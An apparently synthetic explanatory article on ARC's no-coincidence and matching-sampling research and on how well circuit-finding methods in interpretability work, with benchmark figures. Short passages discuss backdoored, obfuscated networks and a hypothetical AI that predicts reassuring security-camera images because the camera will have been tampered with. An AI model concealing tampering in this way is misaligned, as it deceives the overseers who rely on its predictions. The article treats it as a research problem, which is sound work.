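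Dunbar and Aaronson propose a version of the conjecture for networks with n inputs, each −1 or 1, and n outputs. The coincidence is that no input makes all the outputs negative. As stated, this is too common. Each of the 2ⁿ inputs makes all n outputs negative with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so if the outputs behave independently, about 37 per cent of random networks have the property. No verifier can accept all of those and reject 99 per cent of random networks. Considering only half of the outputs would fix this, since we would then expect 2^(n/2) inputs to make them all negative, instead of one.

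Another gap is harder to close. Dunbar and Aaronson show only that the dependence between outputs shrinks polynomially as the network gets wider, while for random reversible circuits it is exponentially small. A polynomially small error is far too large to confirm that a property has a probability as small as e^(−2ⁿ). They take no position on whether their version is true.

### Competing with sampling

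The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now measures its progress against random sampling. Researchers usually estimate how often a network makes some mistake by running it on random inputs and counting the mistakes. In *Competing with sampling* (2025), ARC proposes the matching sampling principle, under which an algorithm that reads the network's weights and has a suitable explanation of the network can always estimate this frequency at least as accurately as sampling, in about the same time.

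Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each of which holds for one input in a million. If we can tell from the network's structure that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. About three million samples are enough to estimate all three probabilities, whereas it would take about 10¹⁸ samples to see one catastrophe.

An explanation can also correct a naive estimate. In the circuit "(x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃)" with random bits, each half is true a quarter of the time, so treating the halves as independent gives a probability of 1/16 that the whole circuit is true. The correct probability is 1/8 because both halves use x₂, and that shared bit is all the explanation has to include.

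ARC requires the algorithm to be "mechanistic", a term that has no formal definition yet. Roughly, it means the algorithm may never assume that the network behaves on untested inputs as it does on tested ones. If a network outputs 1 on a hundred tested inputs and the explanation gives no reason for this, the algorithm may count those hundred outputs but infer nothing from them about other inputs.

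The principle has two forms. In the main form, a suitable explanation exists, and its length is at most proportional to the number of weights. In the "train and explain" form, a second algorithm monitors the training and writes the explanation in about the time training takes. This second form commits ARC to a way of finding explanations, but no longer requires that anyone can check them. For example, a training process might try many random networks and keep one that is unusual by luck. The explanation could then include the claim that the network is a lucky draw, but not a short proof of it.

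| Claim | A short explanation exists | It can be checked | It can be found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-coincidence conjecture | yes | yes, with rare errors | not claimed |
| Matching sampling, main form | yes | not required | not claimed |
| Matching sampling, "train and explain" | yes | not required | yes, in about the time training takes |

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) points out that analysing a network's finished weights may be hopeless if someone has obfuscated the network, as in the backdoor game of Christiano and colleagues. This is why it matters to watch the training.

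The most advanced results so far are for networks with random weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, summarise the values in each layer by their averages, their covariances and correlations among three or more neurons. They calculate each layer's summary from the one before, without running any inputs through the network. They prove that this method is faster than sampling by a factor of the network's width for polynomial activation functions, a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently strict error target.

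They also tested ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer, measuring computation in arithmetic operations. Their best methods outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The advantage was especially large for rare events. Using as much computation as about 5,700 samples require, the method estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than that many samples could detect, with a relative error below 30 per cent.

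These results provide little evidence about explanations, because a random network has learned nothing that needs explaining, and the method uses no advice. The evidence from trained networks, which are the real test, is weaker. When Wu and colleagues used their method to train a small network to imitate another, it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes experiments on language models with one to four layers. Methods that used the models' internal values beat plain sampling, but methods that steered towards inputs likely to trigger the rare event did better than both. Winer, who wrote the 2026 overview of ARC's research, concedes that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case where an explanation has to supply structure, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

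### Two mechanisms behind the same output

Even someone who understands how a computation works may be unable to tell why it gave a particular output. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this worry with Fermat's test for prime numbers. The test for a number n is to pick a random number a below n and check whether aⁿ leaves a remainder of a when divided by n. It always does if n is prime. With n = 15 and a = 2, 2¹⁵ = 32,768 leaves a remainder of 8 instead of 2, which shows that 15 is not prime.

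But 561 = 3 · 11 · 17 passes for every a. If p is prime and an exponent is one more than a multiple of p − 1, raising a number to that exponent doesn't change its remainder on division by p. For the primes 3, 11 and 17, p − 1 is 2, 10 and 16, and 560 is a multiple of all three. So a⁵⁶¹ and a leave the same remainder on division by 3, 11 and 17, and therefore by 561.

So a number passes the test for every a if it is either prime or a Carmichael number, which is a composite number whose factors happen to fit together like this. We understand both mechanisms completely, but to see directly which one applies to a large number, we would have to factor it, which is slow.

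Better tests exist in this case. The Rabin–Miller test uses the fact that, for a prime n, only 1 and n − 1 have squares that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by n. Dividing 2²⁸⁰ by 561 leaves a remainder of 1, but dividing 2¹⁴⁰ by 561 leaves 67. The square of 67 is 8 · 561 + 1, so 67 is an extra square root of 1 and 561 can't be prime. Another test, a randomised version of AKS, expands (a + X)ⁿ. For a prime n, all the coefficients between the first and the last are multiples of n. For (1 + X)⁵ they are 5, 10, 10 and 5, but (1 + X)⁴ has a coefficient of 6, which isn't a multiple of 4. In practice, the test checks a shortened form of the expansion.

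Mathematicians knew Fermat's test for primes long before they had fast tests that were reliable, and there is no obvious automatic way to derive a reliable test from Fermat's. Training might likewise produce a network whose outputs arise in two different ways, without producing a test to tell them apart. ARC worries about an AI that predicts what a security camera will show. It could predict a reassuring picture because all is well or because someone will have tampered with the camera. If no efficient algorithm can separate the two cases, interpretability methods can't either, even though nobody has hidden anything.

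The ARC post says that its author knew of no function that has two clearly distinct mechanisms but no known fast way to tell them apart. This is weak evidence, because nobody has defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely enough to search for counterexamples properly. The post estimates a roughly 20 per cent chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and sufficient to rule out sensor tampering.

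### Do trained networks have full explanations at all?

Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, doubts the no-coincidence principle even within mathematics (*Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, 2025). The Hadamard conjecture worries Matolcsi most. It states that for every multiple of 4 there is a square table of that size, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect this to be true, but Matolcsi and colleagues at ARC couldn't find a simple reason for it. ARC therefore has to believe either that the conjecture is false or that it has a simple explanation nobody has found.

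A further problem is that some of what trained networks do has no explanation inside them. GPT-2, an early language model, continues "Barack" with "Obama" for reasons that lie in American history, so an explanation of the network has to include the pairing as an unexplained fact. But if any regularity can be included this way, so can "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to", and the explanation would then be useless for detecting deception.

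The opposite mistake is to explain too much. A model may encode that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without encoding any link between the two. A search that rewards deeper explanations could use all its compute working out that gravity explains both, which the model never learned. Matolcsi puts the chance that ARC's full plan succeeds at about zero.

In a 2026 reply to Matolcsi, Christiano separates facts about the data from facts about computation. An explanation may assume facts about the data, the simpler the better, but must account for all the facts about computation. For example, it could assume that "Obama" follows "Barack", which is a simple fact about text. The claim that a particular model always behaves well wouldn't qualify, because it is about as complicated as the model itself. This criterion is clearer than what ARC had before, but ARC hasn't yet tested it on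 real data. ARC can't yet fully explain even the tiny networks in its AlgZoo collection, which do tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list. Christiano estimates that ARC has about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

Even complete success might not give people knowledge they can use. ARC's explanations may be as large as the network and just as unreadable, since only another algorithm has to use them. Christiano expects an explanation of a chess program to predict how often the program wins, with less computation than playing the games would take. But the explanation wouldn't let anyone teach a person the rules of chess. Doctors with such an explanation of the disease-predicting network might learn how often it fails but still not know which sign it relies on.

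## How well do search methods do on real networks?

Training may produce networks whose circuits are much easier to find than those in the hardness proofs. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility and name redundancy as one kind of structure that would help, but they write that the evidence so far is against it. They cite experiments in which search methods returned unfaithful circuits, circuits with superfluous parts, or different results under slightly different settings.

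Other findings suggest that training does favour structure that people can find. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues traced circuits through the ordinary neurons of language models. They found that these neurons describe the computation as sparsely as features extracted by a separately trained network. This is encouraging, but the existence of small circuits doesn't show that a fast method can find them, since the networks in the Clique proof also contain small circuits.

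### Scoring every connection

Most searches on language models score each connection between components, called an edge, separately, which avoids having to choose among combinations of edges. The components are usually attention heads, which move information between words, and whole MLP layers.

To score an edge exactly, researchers use activation patching. On an input such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", they replace the edge's value with its value on a counterfactual input that has a different right answer, then measure how much the model's preference for "Mary" changes. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) counts more than 79,000 edges in the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-2B, so exact scoring takes more than 79,000 runs for every pair of inputs.

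Attribution patching estimates all the scores from a few runs. For each edge, it multiplies the gradient, which is the rate at which the preference changes when the edge's value changes slightly, by the difference between the edge's values on the original and counterfactual inputs. The estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose an edge's value a affects the preference through relu(a − 2), and a is 1 on the original input and 5 on the counterfactual one. Patching the edge raises the relu's output from 0 to 3, but the gradient at a = 1 is zero, so attribution patching gives the edge a score of zero.

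Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, reduced this error by averaging the gradient over several points between the two values. In the example, the gradients at 1.4, 2.2, 3, 3.8 and 4.6 are 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Their average is 0.8, and multiplying it by the difference of 4 gives 3.2, close to the true 3. This method is called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG. One version moves the model's input towards the counterfactual in steps, usually five, so the number of runs doesn't depend on the size of the model. Another version moves the activations of one layer at a time, which multiplies the number of runs by the number of layers. Both versions then use a simple rule to assemble a circuit from the edges with the highest scores.

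These scores ignore how edges interact, and the difficulty in the Clique proof comes entirely from interactions. In the network built from the triangle and a fourth point, switching off any one of the four line neurons leaves the output at 1. All four neurons score zero, so the scores don't distinguish the triangle's lines from the extra one. If EAP-IG finds the right circuits in trained networks, those networks must differ from the ones in the proof.

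### Tests with a known circuit

Researchers can test search methods on networks whose circuits they know in advance. According to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), Tracr, an early tool, compiled programs directly into a transformer's weights, and InterpBench, a later collection, contains more realistic transformers with known circuits.

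*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares EAP-IG with the paper's own method, CircuitLasso, on 17 InterpBench tasks. CircuitLasso records activations on many inputs, without changing anything inside the model, and fits a linear formula that predicts each component's activation from those of earlier components. A penalty on coefficient size pushes most coefficients to exactly zero, and the remaining ones become the circuit's edges.

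| Method | Wrong edges per circuit | Seconds per circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 3.61 | 33.7 |
| EAP-IG | 2.98 | 49.1 |
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16.3 |
| CircuitLasso, nonlinear version | 2.84 | about 60 |

An edge counts as wrong if the method misses it or wrongly includes it. Missing edges made up 81 per cent of CircuitLasso's errors and 75 per cent of EAP-IG's. Fast methods can come within a few edges of the right answer, at least in small networks trained to contain one particular circuit.

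CircuitLasso relies on correlations, so it can link two components that are active together even if neither affects the other. These tests may not expose that weakness. In GPT-2 small, CircuitLasso linked a feature for hunger and thirst to a feature for words ending in "-self". Yin and colleagues suspect that the method did so because the two often occur together in the training sentences.

For *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) also trained a transformer to do the task about Mary and John using a known circuit. They measured how often a method ranks an edge in the circuit above one outside it, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The two versions of EAP-IG scored 0.81 and 0.71. Plain attribution patching scored between 0.73 and 0.78, depending on what replaced the original values.

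Exact patching scored only 0.28, although it computes the true effect of each edge. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. They had to use fewer examples because the method is slow, and the effect of removing one edge may not predict the effect of removing several. The second reason can't be the full explanation, because the gradient methods also score edges one at a time and did much better.

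For ordinary language models, nobody knows the true circuit, so the benchmark measures how closely circuits of different sizes reproduce the model's preference for the right answer. A distance of 0 is a perfect match, and random circuits score about 0.75. In Llama 3.1 8B, the version of EAP-IG that needs less compute scored 0.01 on the Mary and John task and 0.00 on arithmetic. It did worse on simple multiple-choice questions about colours (0.14) and on hard school science questions (0.22).

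We can learn little from these distances about the smallest circuits. The benchmark averages over all sizes from no edges to every edge, so circuits with less than 3 per cent of the edges get only about 3 per cent of the weight. A method could score about 0.03 even if none of its circuits below that size reproduced any of the behaviour. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark also favours the most successful methods, because it removes edges the same way those methods do.

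*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest in which three teams entered circuit-finding methods on the same benchmark. One team combined the scores of several methods, which lowered the best distance for a small Qwen model on the colour questions from 0.05 to 0.04. Another discarded edges that helped on some data samples and hurt on others. This worked well on most tasks, but on the colour questions in Llama 3.1 8B it scored 0.45, far worse than the standard methods.

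### Circuits that change with the examples

*Certified Circuits* reports that different examples of the same concept can lead to different circuits, and proposes a remedy. It makes 1,000 randomly altered copies of the set of examples. For images, each example has a 60 per cent chance of being deleted from each copy. An existing search method is then run on every copy, and only the components it almost always selects are kept. For images, the threshold is 95 per cent of the copies.

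With those settings, the procedure guarantees that adding, removing or replacing any one example won't change a decision to include or exclude a component, except where it left the component undecided. With more examples, the guarantee can cover up to 59 such changes. The procedure takes only about 2.4 times as long as a single search because it reuses most of the computation.

On three language tasks with GPT-2 small, the certified circuits had 58, 38 and 75 per cent fewer edges than those EAP-IG found, and all of them were 100 per cent accurate. In an image classifier, certified circuits kept 34 per cent of the components instead of 70 per cent and raised accuracy from 83 to 95 per cent.

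The accuracy figures for images are less impressive than they look, because the experimenters tested each circuit only on images of its own class. A circuit that labelled every picture "crocodile" would score 100 per cent on crocodiles. On one set of unusually difficult photographs, the certified circuits scored 94 per cent and the full network 7 per cent. The circuits were therefore unfaithful to the network on most of these photographs, since they were right where it was wrong. The guarantee doesn't ensure faithfulness either, because a search can return the same wrong circuit every time.

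Some instability may also come from the model itself. Sun measured the importance of every edge in Gemma-2-2B on 64 kinds of addition problem, which differed in how many digits each number had. The problems fell into roughly five groups according to which edges mattered, such as those where the first number was longer and those where the second was. Swapping which number was longer sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20 per cent. If the model adds differently in these cases, a search that returned one stable circuit for addition would be misleading.

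### Training networks to have smaller circuits

Researchers can also try to train networks that are easier to search. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small OpenAI language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

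"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" compared ordinary language models with sparse ones, in which most weights are zero, on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. To find each circuit, the researchers used a gradient-based method to train a switch for each component, rewarding accurate answers and small circuits. They replaced the activations of switched-off components with their averages. When the sparse and ordinary models performed equally well on the training text, the sparse models' circuits had about one sixteenth as many edges. The sparse circuit for closing quotation marks had 12 components and 9 edges, and the researchers could explain each step.

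For a model of a given size, greater sparsity (fewer connections) makes the circuits smaller but the model less capable. Larger sparse models can recover the lost capability, but Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. They also found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they expect such networks never to be as efficient as the most capable models.

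Networks with few connections can still be hard cases. The network built from a graph with 1,000 points and 20,000 lines has 61,000 nonzero weights out of about 20 million possible connections between neighbouring layers. That is about 3 in 1,000, similar to the sparse models, yet finding the smallest circuits in such networks is NP-hard. If circuits in sparse models are easier to find, the reason must be something more specific than sparsity about how training arranges the connections.

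In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) later switched off one weight at a time in sparse and ordinary models. They asked a language model to write a short rule for where in a text each weight matters, then checked the rule on new text. The rules held up reliably for 15 and 9.6 per cent of the nonzero weights sampled in two sparse models, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two ordinary ones, so even in the sparse models the method found no reliable rule for most weights.

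Limiting how many neurons are active at once, instead of how many connections exist, may take less compute. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model of this kind with small, readable circuits, and reports that a moderate increase in width can make up for even extreme sparsity. Whether this works for the largest models is unknown. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) still lists scalability among the field's open problems.

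### Small circuits that are wrong

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of the three tasks, but only some did on the third. Drori then checked whether the circuits matched what the models were doing.

By switching off certain components, a search can build a behaviour that the full model doesn't have. In one test, Drori invented a nonsense task that the model was unlikely to have learned, which was to continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search still found a circuit of about 30 components that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. For the real task of choosing "he" or "she", the circuit had about 10 components.

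Another test used sentences that name two people, where the right pronoun, "him" or "her", refers to the first. Every sentence used for the search paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could find the right pronoun either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. Drori ran the search 100 times with different random settings and kept the 77 circuits that did well on these sentences. Many of them were wrong almost every time when both people had the same gender. The full model was right in 81 per cent of those cases, so it must have been using a different method from those circuits.

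Drori set switched-off components to zero because this gave smaller circuits, but later thought that setting them to their average values, as in the OpenAI experiments, might have been more faithful. With averages, the circuit for choosing "he" or "she" needed about 100 components instead of 10. These results are evidence against the search method, not against sparse training. Selecting for small circuits with good scores may produce circuits that exploit the scoring.

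### Learning from a network without its smallest circuit

People have learned useful things from networks without solving the hard search problem. Schut and colleagues (2025) extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself. They looked for directions in its activations that separate its chosen lines of play from weaker ones. They kept the concepts that another network could learn from examples and that seemed to be missing from human games. Four grandmasters studied positions that illustrated these concepts and then did better on new positions of the same kind.

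The search looked for a direction that separates two sets of activations, so it didn't have to find any circuit, let alone the smallest one. Finding such a direction is a convex optimisation problem, which fast algorithms can solve. The grandmasters had to work out the idea from examples, and nobody learned how AlphaZero computes it. Four players are a small sample, but the experiment shows that people can learn an idea from a network without knowing its circuits.

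Yin and colleagues used CircuitLasso to find which features a classifier relied on to predict people's professions from their biographies. The classifier used the activations of Gemma-2-9B, and profession was correlated with gender in its training data. CircuitLasso selected 59 relevant features in 107 seconds, while a method based on patching took 908 seconds. People then identified the features related to gender and switched them off. After the classifier was retrained without them, its accuracy on balanced data rose from 70.8 per cent to 96.9 per cent. A simpler method that selects features without tracing a circuit reached 95 per cent.

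A small circuit makes the mechanism easier to understand. Gao and colleagues found that one of their sparse models detects whether a list is nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. This suggested that a long list would dilute the signal and cause the model to leave out a closing bracket. The full model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The circuit had to be small enough for a researcher to understand in about a day, but it didn't have to be proven the smallest.

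### Telling the causes of failure apart

When a search returns a poor circuit, the hardness of the problem is only one of several possible causes. Each would leave different signs:

| Possible cause | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| The search is hard | an exact solver finds much smaller circuits than fast methods, using the same components, data and test |
| The units are wrong | changing what counts as a component improves the circuits a lot |
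| The measure of faithfulness is poor | circuits with good scores fail other tests of whether they match the model |
| There is too little data | circuits improve or stop changing when researchers add examples |

We have direct evidence for the last three. Drori's nonsense circuit scored well for a behaviour the model didn't have, so the measure was at fault. The circuits that failed when both people had the same gender came from examples that couldn't distinguish the two strategies. A few sentences about two women or two men would have helped, but more examples of the same kind wouldn't have.

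The choice of units can also make a large difference. In the benchmark of Mueller and colleagues, EAP-IG scored 0.03 on the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small when it chose individual edges. A version that chose whole components, each with all its outgoing edges, scored 0.27. More elaborate units aren't always better. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines a popular tool that replaces a model's neurons with features that can act on several later layers at once. In a toy model with a known circuit, the tool produced the right output but misrepresented the mechanism, turning a computation with several steps into a sum of single steps.

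Most of the failed searches that Adolfi and colleagues cite came from experiments that weren't designed to separate the difficulty of searching from other causes of failure. These failures are therefore weak evidence against the idea that real networks have structure that makes circuits easier to find.

A better experiment would be to train networks of increasing size on the same task and look for circuits that reproduce a fixed list of outputs. An exact solver and a fast method would both search each network using the same components, inputs and test of faithfulness, so any difference in the size of their circuits would be due to the search. Researchers could also run the solver on networks of the same size built from graphs, as in the Clique proof. If its running time grew slowly with size on the trained networks but very quickly on the constructed ones, that would be good evidence that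 training avoids the hard cases.

It isn't clear whether anyone has run this experiment, but there are two partial versions. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) describes one, in which a contest team used integer programming to choose the connected set of edges with the highest total score. The exact solver achieved much higher totals than greedy selection, but its circuits were hardly more faithful, which suggests that the problem was the scores rather than the search. But adding up separate scores leaves out the interactions that make the original problem hard, so the result doesn't show whether finding a smallest faithful circuit is hard in these models. The solver also became slow as the number of edges grew.

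Hadad and colleagues used greedy search to find circuits, and some matched the lower bound on size from their hitting-set method, which means they were the smallest possible. But the networks had only 34 removable neurons, so the experiment can't show how the gap between greedy circuit size and the lower bound changes as networks grow.
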